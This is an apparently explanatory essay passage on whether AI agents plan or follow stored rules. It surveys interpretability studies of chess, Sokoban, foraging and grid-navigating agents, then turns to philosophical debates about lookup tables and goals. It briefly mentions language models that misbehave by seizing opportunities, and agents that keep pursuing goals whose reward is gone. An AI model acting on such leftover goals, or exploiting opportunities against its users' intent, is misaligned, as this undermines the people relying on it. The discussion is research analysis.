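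A simple bet shows only whether the agent should give the event a probability above or below one half. To find the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the bet until the lottery's chance reaches 0.7, the observer can infer that the event has a probability of about 0.7.

The agent may also be in one of several worlds without being told which. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies what the agent must remember in that case. Suppose the gap in the wall between the third and fourth columns is in the south row on some days and the north row on others. A table indexed only by room and goal must then sometimes give the wrong direction from room 13 when the robot has a letter for room 15. If the robot passes a sign showing where the gap is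 before it starts from room 13, it has to remember what the sign showed.

Yamin and colleagues proved that any agent that does nearly as well as possible in both worlds must have different memories when it reaches such a room, and they calculated how different those memories must be. In this building, any wrong move from room 13 adds at least one move to the route. If the robot wastes at most 0.1 moves on average in each version, and we ignore discounting, the two distributions of memory contents must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they never overlap.

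One remembered bit, "gap north" or "gap south", is enough for this, and a table could use it as an extra index, so no map is required. In a second theorem, Yamin and colleagues gave conditions under which an observer can recover the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory. The memory must contain enough information to predict how well each action would do at a set of test goals about the next situation. The result largely follows from that assumption, because predicting success at those goals already means predicting where each action leads.

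### Changed worlds and causal models

In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents whose world changes. An agent that keeps performing well across a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes what affects what. Yamin and colleagues report that Ceriscioli and Mohan later extended the result to sequences of decisions.

Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new worlds takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose a corridor has a light and an automatic door, and the light is on exactly when the door is open. Either the light triggers the door or the door triggers the light. A robot that can predict the state of both after each of its actions knows enough to pursue any goal in this corridor, whichever explanation is true. But if someone disconnects the light, the robot can't tell whether the door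 will still open, because the transition probabilities it learned fit both explanations.

Nayebi also points out that a model of transition probabilities gives the chance of each result for each action, but usually not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. If the robot slips while going south from room 13, we can't tell from the model whether its wheels would also have slipped if it had gone east.

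### The good regulator theorem

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, usually summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that tries to make the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each situation in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed response as a model.

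By this standard, even a robot that goes east in every situation would count as a model of the building, since it reliably ends up in the east column. It would fail the either-or test, because the best first move in that test changes as k rises.

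## Do trained neural networks store rules or look ahead?

Success at many goals doesn't show how a trained neural network picks its actions, because its policy can contain a world model that it never uses for planning. The network may have learned many narrow rules that each recognise a pattern and favour an action. A chess network with such rules might favour a knight move that attacks two pieces at once simply because such moves usually turned out well in training. Or it may have learned to work out where its moves lead before it chooses one.

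Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that its outputs earn more reward or match the training examples more closely. Nobody programs the network to store rules or to look ahead, so researchers have to find out after training which it does.

### Reading and changing activations

As a network processes an input, each layer computes numbers called activations. To find out what these numbers represent, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts something from them, such as where the agent will be in ten moves. If the probe predicts well, either the activations contain that information or the probe computed it from other information in them. To guard against the second possibility, researchers keep the probe simple and compare it with one trained on the raw input or on an untrained network.

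Even then, the network may not use the information. Suppose the post robot follows its 25-line table for reaching room 25, and always goes from room 13 through rooms 18, 23 and 24. An observer who has seen enough trips can tell from the robot's sensors that it is in room 13 and predict that it will be in room 24 three moves later, although the table contains no predictions.

Researchers therefore also intervene by changing some activations and checking whether the behaviour changes. If overwriting the activations that seem to represent a later move makes the network choose a different first move, its choice depended on those activations. This does not show that the network is a planner, because a planner also compares the consequences of different actions.

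### A chess network that looks two turns ahead

In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess using the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess program. The network plays without a separate search program, yet its strength is arguably close to a grandmaster's, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). This result fits both hypotheses. Stockfish had done its calculations in advance, as minimax had for Shah's table player, so the network may have stored the results as rules, or it may have learned to search internally.

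Jenner and colleagues studied the internal workings of a similar network, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine searches through possible continuations, but they examined only the network, which takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move. It has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it computes separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see what it represents at a particular square.

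The researchers needed positions that are hard to judge by appearance. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, they removed those that a smaller, weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500. In one, White moves a knight to a square where Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook. The knight move is good only because of the rook move, the third move counting both sides.

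For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that changed Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on the altered board, copied the activations for one square in one layer, and pasted them into a run on the original board. If the probability of the correct move fell, the original activations for that square had held information that Leela needed.

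The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Doing the same for the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered one and the one where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37.

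Components called attention heads carry information between squares. One head often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads link squares in the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves. When the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square through the heads that matched the piece landing there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Cruz, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), later identified more heads involved in look-ahead.

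A simple probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The probe and the interventions show that in these positions Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But Jenner and colleagues studied only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. The puzzles were also unusual. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often because it captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

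### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network can look ahead and still make the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a choice of move from every layer of the same network by switching off all the later layers and letting the network's output stage convert the activations into move probabilities. The chess rating of these choices rose from 351 at the input to 1,028 halfway through and 2,268 at the end.

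In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using the same filters that gave them 23,601 solved ones. They kept a puzzle only if the network, given the first move, assigned each of its own later moves a probability above 50 per cent.

They then repeated the tests for look-ahead. A probe could still read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. Cutting the connection between the squares of the third and first moves again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. The look-ahead was therefore working, but something later in the network outweighed it.

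Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a preference for safe play. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. To test their suspicion, they used positions from ordinary games to calculate which change in the activations makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way in one of the last layers. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent.

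The push may have done more than let through solutions that a layer had already found. With it, the network also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, and it failed 129 that it used to get right. Pushing the network towards riskier moves should help with puzzles in general, because their solutions are often sacrifices. The experiment supports the idea that a preference for safer moves outweighed the solution, but it doesn't show exactly how.

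The same network also estimates who will win from any position. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the player's chances higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. A planner that tried both moves and compared these estimates would have avoided nearly all the mistakes. The full engine makes such comparisons, and it recovers the forgotten solutions when it has enough time to search.

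Leela therefore combines look-ahead with something that behaves like a stored rule, "prefer safe moves", which is sensible in most games. Sandmann and colleagues took the search that had produced Leela's training examples and ran it on the forgotten puzzles. It put 93 per cent of its weight on the correct move, so training on such positions would have favoured the solution, but they had probably never come up.

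### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Unlike Leela, which learned from examples produced by a search program, the agent studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) learned only from rewards. It played Sokoban on an 8 by 8 grid, where it had to push four boxes onto four targets. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. The agent is called model-free because its designers gave it no world model and trained it by trial and error, over 250 million moves. It may still have learned to act on predictions.

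The agent's network has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. It updates this memory three times before every move. Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would take the form of two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". They trained probes to read these facts from that square's 32 numbers alone. The probes did far better than similar ones that received only the contents of the square.

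When the answers were drawn as arrows on the board, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, which Bush and colleagues compare to a search that runs from both ends. In some examples the agent first drew a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the short route was blocked. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mainly from examples like these, so it is weaker than the evidence that the plans exist.

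They also made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates. The arrows then predicted what it later did more accurately. The extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point in training when the probes could first read its plans reliably. A lookup table would gain nothing from waiting, because it would return the same entry each time.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route.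 For comparison, they added patterns from untrained probes.

| Layer changed | Long walk, trained probe (%) | Long walk, untrained probe (%) | Long push, trained probe (%) | Long push, untrained probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained patterns redirected the agent's walk almost every time, but redirected its pushes less reliably. In the examples the researchers show, the agent's remaining arrows changed to fit the new route. This is much stronger evidence of planning than a probe alone could give.

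The interventions are also relevant to new goals. The agent has no input for a request to avoid certain squares, just as the post robot's table has none for "avoid 13". But the researchers made the agent solve the level another way by marking those squares "never" in its memory, much as a programmer can make a planner's search skip room 13. Sokoban suits this approach because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game, but whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains open.

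### Predicting where a foraging agent will go

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes agents in a less orderly world than Sokoban. The agents search for food and water on a 96 by 96 grid while avoiding predators and finding time to sleep. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill. Each agent sees only its surroundings, and after each death it starts again in an unfamiliar arena. Like the Sokoban agent, it received no world model and no training in planning.

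The agent began each life by looping out from its starting point in different directions and back, as some foraging insects do. Later it travelled more directly between patches it had already found. It tended to return to recently visited patches that had supplied plenty of food. An agent that responded only to what it could currently see couldn't have done this, and agents without memory did not survive for long.

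A decoder could accurately predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead from its internal memory. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this a strong indicator of planning, but they did not run interventions like those in Sokoban. They had also trained the agent to keep track of its own position, which improved its performance in the largest arenas. If its memory contains its position, its heading and the patches it has visited, a decoder may be able to predict the rest of the trip from the agent's usual behaviour, as the observer did with the post robot, even if the agent isn't planning. The agent may well plan its trips, but a better test would be to change the predicted destination in its memory and see whether it turns.

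### A language model and a useless key

Unlike these agents, language models can write down their reasoning before they act. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on grids 7 to 15 squares wide. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. Its moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on memories of particular layouts.

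The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of them. Three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key.

In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas an agent indifferent between the routes would have done so in about half. The key therefore influenced the route, but there is only weak evidence that it made the model fail. The model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, and with about 100 runs of each kind, a difference of four points could easily be chance.

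The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions. Like Leela's preference for safe moves, the association usually helped in training but still affects behaviour where it no longer helps.

Probes showed that the model had a rough map of the grid. A probe that could combine activations in complicated ways identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares on the grid size where it did best. A simpler probe identified 39 per cent on grids of that size. Even on the largest grids, the estimated positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, but the walls were less clear.

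This map may explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the map the probe recovered. Some of these matches are probably coincidences, since more than one direction is often equally good. The model's moves also fit the real grid better than the recovered map, so some of the map's errors may come from the probe rather than the model.

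Another set of probes predicted the model's next ten moves from its activations. They got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activations from afterwards. The earlier activations were more informative about longer sequences, but probes using them still got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The model therefore represents something about its future route, though far less clearly than the Sokoban agent does.

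Interventions were also less successful. Changing a single layer at the positions where the researchers had read the map didn't alter the model's behaviour. It changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at certain points in the text. The study shows that the model has information about its surroundings and its coming moves, but not how it uses that information. Some of the planning may take place in the written reasoning, where a later step can use the result of an earlier one.

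### What two rounds of training leave behind

An agent that can find its way through unfamiliar mazes may still head for the wrong object. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents pursue after training on one goal or on two in succession. The goals were coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in 8 by 8 mazes. Each round of training lasted three million moves, with a new maze for every attempt.

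The researchers trained 108 agents this way, 12 on one goal and 96 on two. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on, made 276 pairs, and the researchers tested each agent 100 times on every pair.

The agents mostly made consistent choices between objects, although nothing in training had required them to. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score. The scores correctly predicted the agent's choice in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

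Shape generally attracted the agents more than colour did. Crosses attracted them most, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, attracted them least. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds, even though neither was rewarded in the second round. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent became more attracted to that feature and learned less about the new one. After a red diamond, training on a red cross strengthened the attraction to red, but the attraction to crosses stayed much weaker than in an agent trained only on the red cross.

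To predict such effects, Brown and Young developed a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where φ lists the object's features. The table of numbers S, which is the same for all agents, determines how quickly they learn to value each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. When an agent faces objects a and b, the predicted probability that it reaches a first is

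exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

In each round of training, the method repeatedly adjusts w to make the agent more likely to reach the current goal. A correction stops the goal's value from growing without limit. The second round starts with the w from the first.

A simple case shows how this accounts for the experiments. Suppose the agent learns about each feature independently and at the same rate, all values start at zero, and training continues until the goal is worth 2. The method then gives the following values.

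| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the second round does not change the values of blue and diamond. In the third row, red is already worth 1 when the second round begins, so the red cross needs only one more point, which red and cross share. Reversing the order reverses the values of cross and diamond. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals, called blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone.

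Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers, made up of S and two others, to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects in the maze. In the fitted version, training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to crosses as to red.

The method correctly predicted which object an agent would choose in 87.7 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. This figure is for the agents used to fit the method, but the average error was hardly larger for agents left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one round of training also predicted the choices of agents with two rounds much better than chance.

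A version that used only the last round predicted 77.3 per cent of choices, so earlier goals matter. A version that treated both rounds as simultaneous predicted 87.1 per cent, so the order of the goals adds little to the predictions overall, though it has a large effect in some cases. Brown and Young tested only one kind of network in one kind of maze, and trained each agent once.

The study shows that the agents can keep pursuing a goal after the reward that produced it is gone. The rat that kept pressing a lever for food it no longer wanted was repeating an old action, but these agents can take a new route through every maze while still heading for an old goal. The study doesn't determine whether they look ahead in the maze.

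### Are language models tables of shallow circuits?

Some writers on AI alignment think a language model is best understood as an enormous lookup table whose entries are small computations instead of fixed answers. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes through a limited number of layers, which allows only a short chain of steps. On this view, training fills the network with a vast number of these short computations, or shallow circuits. It stores them on top of one another in the same weights and shapes their outputs so that other circuits can use them. The model then solves a problem mostly by selecting suitable circuits.

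The view is meant to explain why language models can do so much without behaving like relentless optimisers. When models get stuck, they often seem to try one familiar strategy after another, and when they misbehave, they seem to take an opportunity without making it part of a longer plan. Defenders of the view are hopeful about safety because, if a model consists of separate shallow circuits, developers could find the harmful ones and weaken them, given enough safety training.

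*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. It predicts that a good human chess player would be only somewhat worse at "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules, but that a language model would be far worse. The example resembles Shah's reversed noughts and crosses, with training data in place of the table. The theory also allows a model to solve a rare task by breaking it into common ones, which makes the theory hard to test because almost any new problem has familiar parts. Testing it would require a way to measure how similar a task is to the training data before seeing whether the model succeeds.

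There is some direct evidence of simple rules. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* compared a language model with rules that predict the next token from how often short sequences occur in the training data. On a collection of simple stories, a rule chosen after seeing the model's prediction agreed with the model's first choice up to 79 per cent of the time. The researchers stress that this describes the predictions without explaining them. Sandmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do arithmetic with heuristics instead of a general method.

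Critics of the shallow-circuits view reply that short steps can add up to long computations. A model that writes out its reasoning can use each result in the next step. Later tokens can also draw on activations computed for earlier ones, so the text isn't the model's only memory. People manage to plan even though they too have a small short-term memory and mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. A system built from simple parts can behave quite differently from any of them, just as a computer can run any program although each of its gates only combines two signals.

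The experiments support the critics on this point. Leela has only 15 layers and chooses its move in a single pass, but it takes a move two turns ahead into account. The Sokoban agent improves its plan by running the same small network repeatedly. Neither is a language model, but both show that limited depth doesn't rule out look-ahead. The language model in the grids fetched a key to open a door every time, but this alone doesn't show whether it planned or followed a familiar routine.

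The experiments also support part of the lookup-table view. The preferences for keys and for safe chess moves look like rules that were useful in training and remain active where they don't apply. Language models may also drop correct answers, as Leela does. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues found in 2024 that after a model had seen false examples, its middle layers could still contain the right answer while later layers replaced it.

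The hopeful conclusion about safety is harder to support. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's look-ahead found the right move, and its rule of playing cautiously is a good one in most games, but together they made Leela play the wrong move. A developer who checked the look-ahead and the rule separately might approve both.

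## If a table acts as a planner would, does it have a goal?

Suppose the post robot uses the 625-line table. It takes every letter to the right room, exactly as a robot that searches a map would. Most people would say that the searching robot is trying to deliver its letters, but it is less obvious whether the robot with the table is trying to do anything. Philosophers had a similar dispute about intelligence decades ago, and the current debate about goals builds on it.

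### Block's conversation machine

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which challenged the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some philosophers and computer scientists treated intelligence as little more than the ability to pass. Block first improved their definition by treating intelligence in conversation as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. People who are paralysed, or who pretend to be stupid, still have this capacity.

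Block then described a machine that has it too. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every one in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the judge's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. A tidier version stores a tree with one reply to each possible remark.

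An unexpected question wouldn't expose the machine. As Block (2010) explained in a comment on LessWrong, the programmers supply a reply to every sequence of letters and spaces a judge could type, including ones that describe devices nobody has invented yet.

Even so, Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible circumstance although only one is intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

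The machine is unintelligent because its processing is so simple. It repeats other people's thoughts, like a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, but Block adds in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it.

McDermott (2013) objects in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that nobody needs to think up the table's replies. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, software could convert it into a table automatically, just as software speeds up other programs by storing results in advance. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the mind program, and that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credited to the original.

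We can do the same to the searching post robot, replacing its search from room 13 to room 25 with the stored answer, "south", and then replacing the searches for the other combinations until all 625 lines are in place. The robot's deliveries never change, and no single replacement seems enough to remove a goal. But each one removes some predictions, so someone who thinks that a goal requires predictions can say that the robot loses its goal gradually, much as a man goes bald. McDermott's argument works only if optimising a program preserves its mental states, which Block denies.

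### From intelligence to goals

Part of Block's argument applies directly to goals. Block points out that an intelligent being's senses can deliver only a finite number of different signals in a finite time. In principle, programmers could therefore give a robot a stored response to every possible history of signals, and the robot could do anything that a person with goals does.

Block's verdict on the table's intelligence is harder to apply to goals. By intelligence he means having thought or reason, and nobody thinks a toaster has either. People attribute goals more readily, and will say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. A machine delivers a letter if it gets the letter to the right room, however it does so, but it works out a route only if certain steps happen inside it. Whether a table can have a goal depends on whether having a goal is more like delivering a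 letter or working out a route.

Block attributes to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach an older argument that wanting something is more than behaving in a certain way. People who want an ice cream will take a cone only if they believe it is ice cream, and only if they don't have a stronger wish, such as to avoid owing someone a favour. Different combinations of beliefs and desires can therefore lead to the same behaviour. A robot may go to room 25 because it wants to deliver a letter there, or because it wants to recharge and believes the charger is there. Moving the charger would reveal the difference, but nothing an observer could do from outside would reveal such a difference in Block's table.

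### The reply that no such table could exist

Block considers the objection that the conversation machine would be impossibly large. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The machine's tree is smaller because it branches only at the judge's remarks, but 50 remarks still give 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

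Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it. He also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or imitating a person who gets bored and stops listening. He admits that these would only postpone the explosion in the table's size.

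The objection works better as a point about evidence. According to McDermott, Copeland and Proudfoot defended Turing this way, arguing that he claimed only that a machine that passes the test in the real world thinks, and that no real machine could pass by using such a table. Harwood's bound on the length of tables supports the same kind of inference, but ruling out a table doesn't show that a program is a planner. The wall-following rule, for example, gives the right move in more mazes than anyone could list, without planning.

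The size objection is much weaker when applied to goals. A table of replies for an hour's conversation would be too large to exist, but a table for a building of 25 rooms or a game of noughts and crosses fits easily on any computer. Anyone who claims that such a table has or lacks a goal needs a reason other than its size.

### Verdicts from behaviour

Some answers depend only on what a system does. To compare them, we can call a table complete if it lists the planner's action for every history the planner could meet, including every new goal or rule it could receive, and partial if any of those lines are missing. The post robot's 625 lines are complete compared with a planner that accepts only room numbers and never changes its map, but partial compared with one that corrects its map when it bumps into a new wall.

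Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the thing will work as its designer intended, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this last way really does have beliefs and desires.

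By this standard, a complete table has the same goals as the planner, because every prediction that works for one works for the other. A partial table meets the standard only to a limited extent. A robot using the 25-line table for room 25 behaves as if it wants to reach that room, and Dennett is willing to apply the intentional stance even to a thermostat. But if builders put up a wall with a gap, we would expect a robot that wants to reach room 25 to look for the gap. The robot with the table keeps walking into the wall, so from then on we predict it better from the design stance, by reading its table.

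An engineer could also predict what the complete table will do from its list, without mentioning goals. Dennett doesn't think this makes the goals unreal. In a later passage, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines a Martian who predicts people's movements by physics alone. The Martian would be amazed that someone who knew only what people wanted could predict where they would end up. The pattern that makes this possible would remain even if many of the physical details changed.

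For intelligence, however, Block reports that Dennett favoured a definition which also required a system to avoid an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. This would exclude the conversation machine, but Block points out that it does so by setting a condition on what happens inside, which concedes the main point. The definition might also exclude people, if human brains only postpone the explosion long enough to cope with everyday life.

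Shah's proposal in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* puts more weight on new circumstances. It says a system has a goal if we can predict what the system will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. If "new" means new to the observer, a complete table passes, since it does what the planner would do in every case the observer tries. If "new" means something nobody prepared the system for, the test can't be applied to a complete table, because the table was prepared for every case. A partial table fails wherever a line is missing, as the noughts-and-crosses table did when the rules were reversed.

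The proposal also needs a limit on what counts as a goal, because otherwise we could predict any table perfectly by saying that its goal is to follow its own entries. Shah wants to exclude this goal and others like "pick actions that start with the letter A", but says it isn't clear how to do so in theory. Shah also warns that we may describe something as pursuing a goal only because we don't know how it works. Similarly, someone who can name the weekday of any date seems less impressive once we learn the trick.

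Adam Shimi, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2020 that goal-directedness is a property of behaviour and not of structure. If two systems would behave identically in every environment, they are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a big lookup table and the other a little person. His reason was that researchers want to know whether an AI system is goal-directed to help them predict how safe and useful it will be, and both depend on what it does. On this view, a complete table of the planner's actions is exactly as goal-directed as the planner. A partial table may match the planner in familiar situations, but it has to be judged on its whole behaviour, including the cases where it fails.

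Critics replied that this reasoning doesn't rule out an inner cause. Anger helps us predict whether someone will throw a punch, but it is still an inner state. Two equally angry people may also act differently because one is tired. Shimi accepted that the argument probably failed, but still wanted systems with identical behaviour to count as equally goal-directed. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi explained that this wasn't behaviourism, since the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires to systems. Shimi also thought researchers would probably have to look inside a system to find out how it would behave.

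### Verdicts from structure

On the opposing view, an agent has a goal only if it represents possible outcomes and uses those representations to choose actions. By this standard, neither the 625-line table nor a complete table has a goal, because their lines contain only situations, goal labels and moves. The robot reads "room 25" from the envelope, but it uses the number only to find a line in the table.

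*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses an example from computer science to distinguish behaviour from mechanism. A nondeterministic automaton is a simple machine that may have several possible next states for the same input, while a deterministic one always has exactly one. A deterministic automaton can imitate a nondeterministic one perfectly, so we can correctly call it nondeterministic in its behaviour and deterministic in its mechanism. In the same way, a table could be goal-directed in its behaviour but not in its mechanism.

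Anyone who holds the structural view needs to specify which structure counts. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) requires two parts that are largely separate from the rest of the system. One is a search process, which takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. The other is a world model, which takes observations and answers the search process's queries. Wentworth does not accept proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts.

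Judged only by its inputs and outputs, the 625-line table could pass for the search process, since it takes in a goal and returns a suitable move. But it isn't one, because it has no separate world model to consult. We can see the difference by changing one entry at a time. Changing the table's line for room 13 and goal 25 changes only that move, whereas changing the searching robot's map so that south from room 13 is blocked may change its routes to several goals. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes intervening on systems to distinguish those that only appear to have goals from those that store information about their goals.

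But a system could plan without these two parts. In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes a program that starts with a rough plan and repeatedly samples several possible models of the world. It improves the plan slightly for each model, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence. In the long run, it should arrive at the same plan as a program that first forms its beliefs about the world and then searches for a plan. Yet its overall beliefs would not be stored anywhere in memory. Shah similarly notes that many people are goal-directed, although there is no goal "baked into" the brain that they use to choose actions.

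In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) find technical and conceptual problems with both behavioural and structural tests, and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The examples so far give some support to this conclusion, because behavioural tests need a rule about which goals count and structural tests need one about which arrangements count.

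### Garrabrant's escape clause

Even if goals depend on structure, behaviour might still be a reliable sign of that structure. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question researchers now call the agent-structure problem. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* notes that the structure usually involves some kind of search.

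Garrabrant's fuller version of the conjecture is that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. This version allows for a giant lookup table, which looks like an obvious counterexample. Garrabrant compares the conjecture to the idea that correlation really does imply causation. If umbrellas and wet pavements go together, neither has to cause the other, but something, such as rain, must explain the connection.

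A table written by a planner, such as the noughts-and-crosses table or the one in Block's machine, fits the conjecture easily.

Selection is a harder case. Suppose a factory builds post robots with random tables, keeps those that deliver the most letters, and copies them with occasional one-line changes. After enough rounds, the tables are excellent, although the factory only compared results and neither it nor the robots ever predicted where a move would lead. If a person chose letter delivery as the criterion, the tables' history still includes an agent, but natural selection had no such person. One contributor to the discussion cited the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. Perhaps the search for this routine took place among the wasp's ancestors, whose successes and failures tested it.

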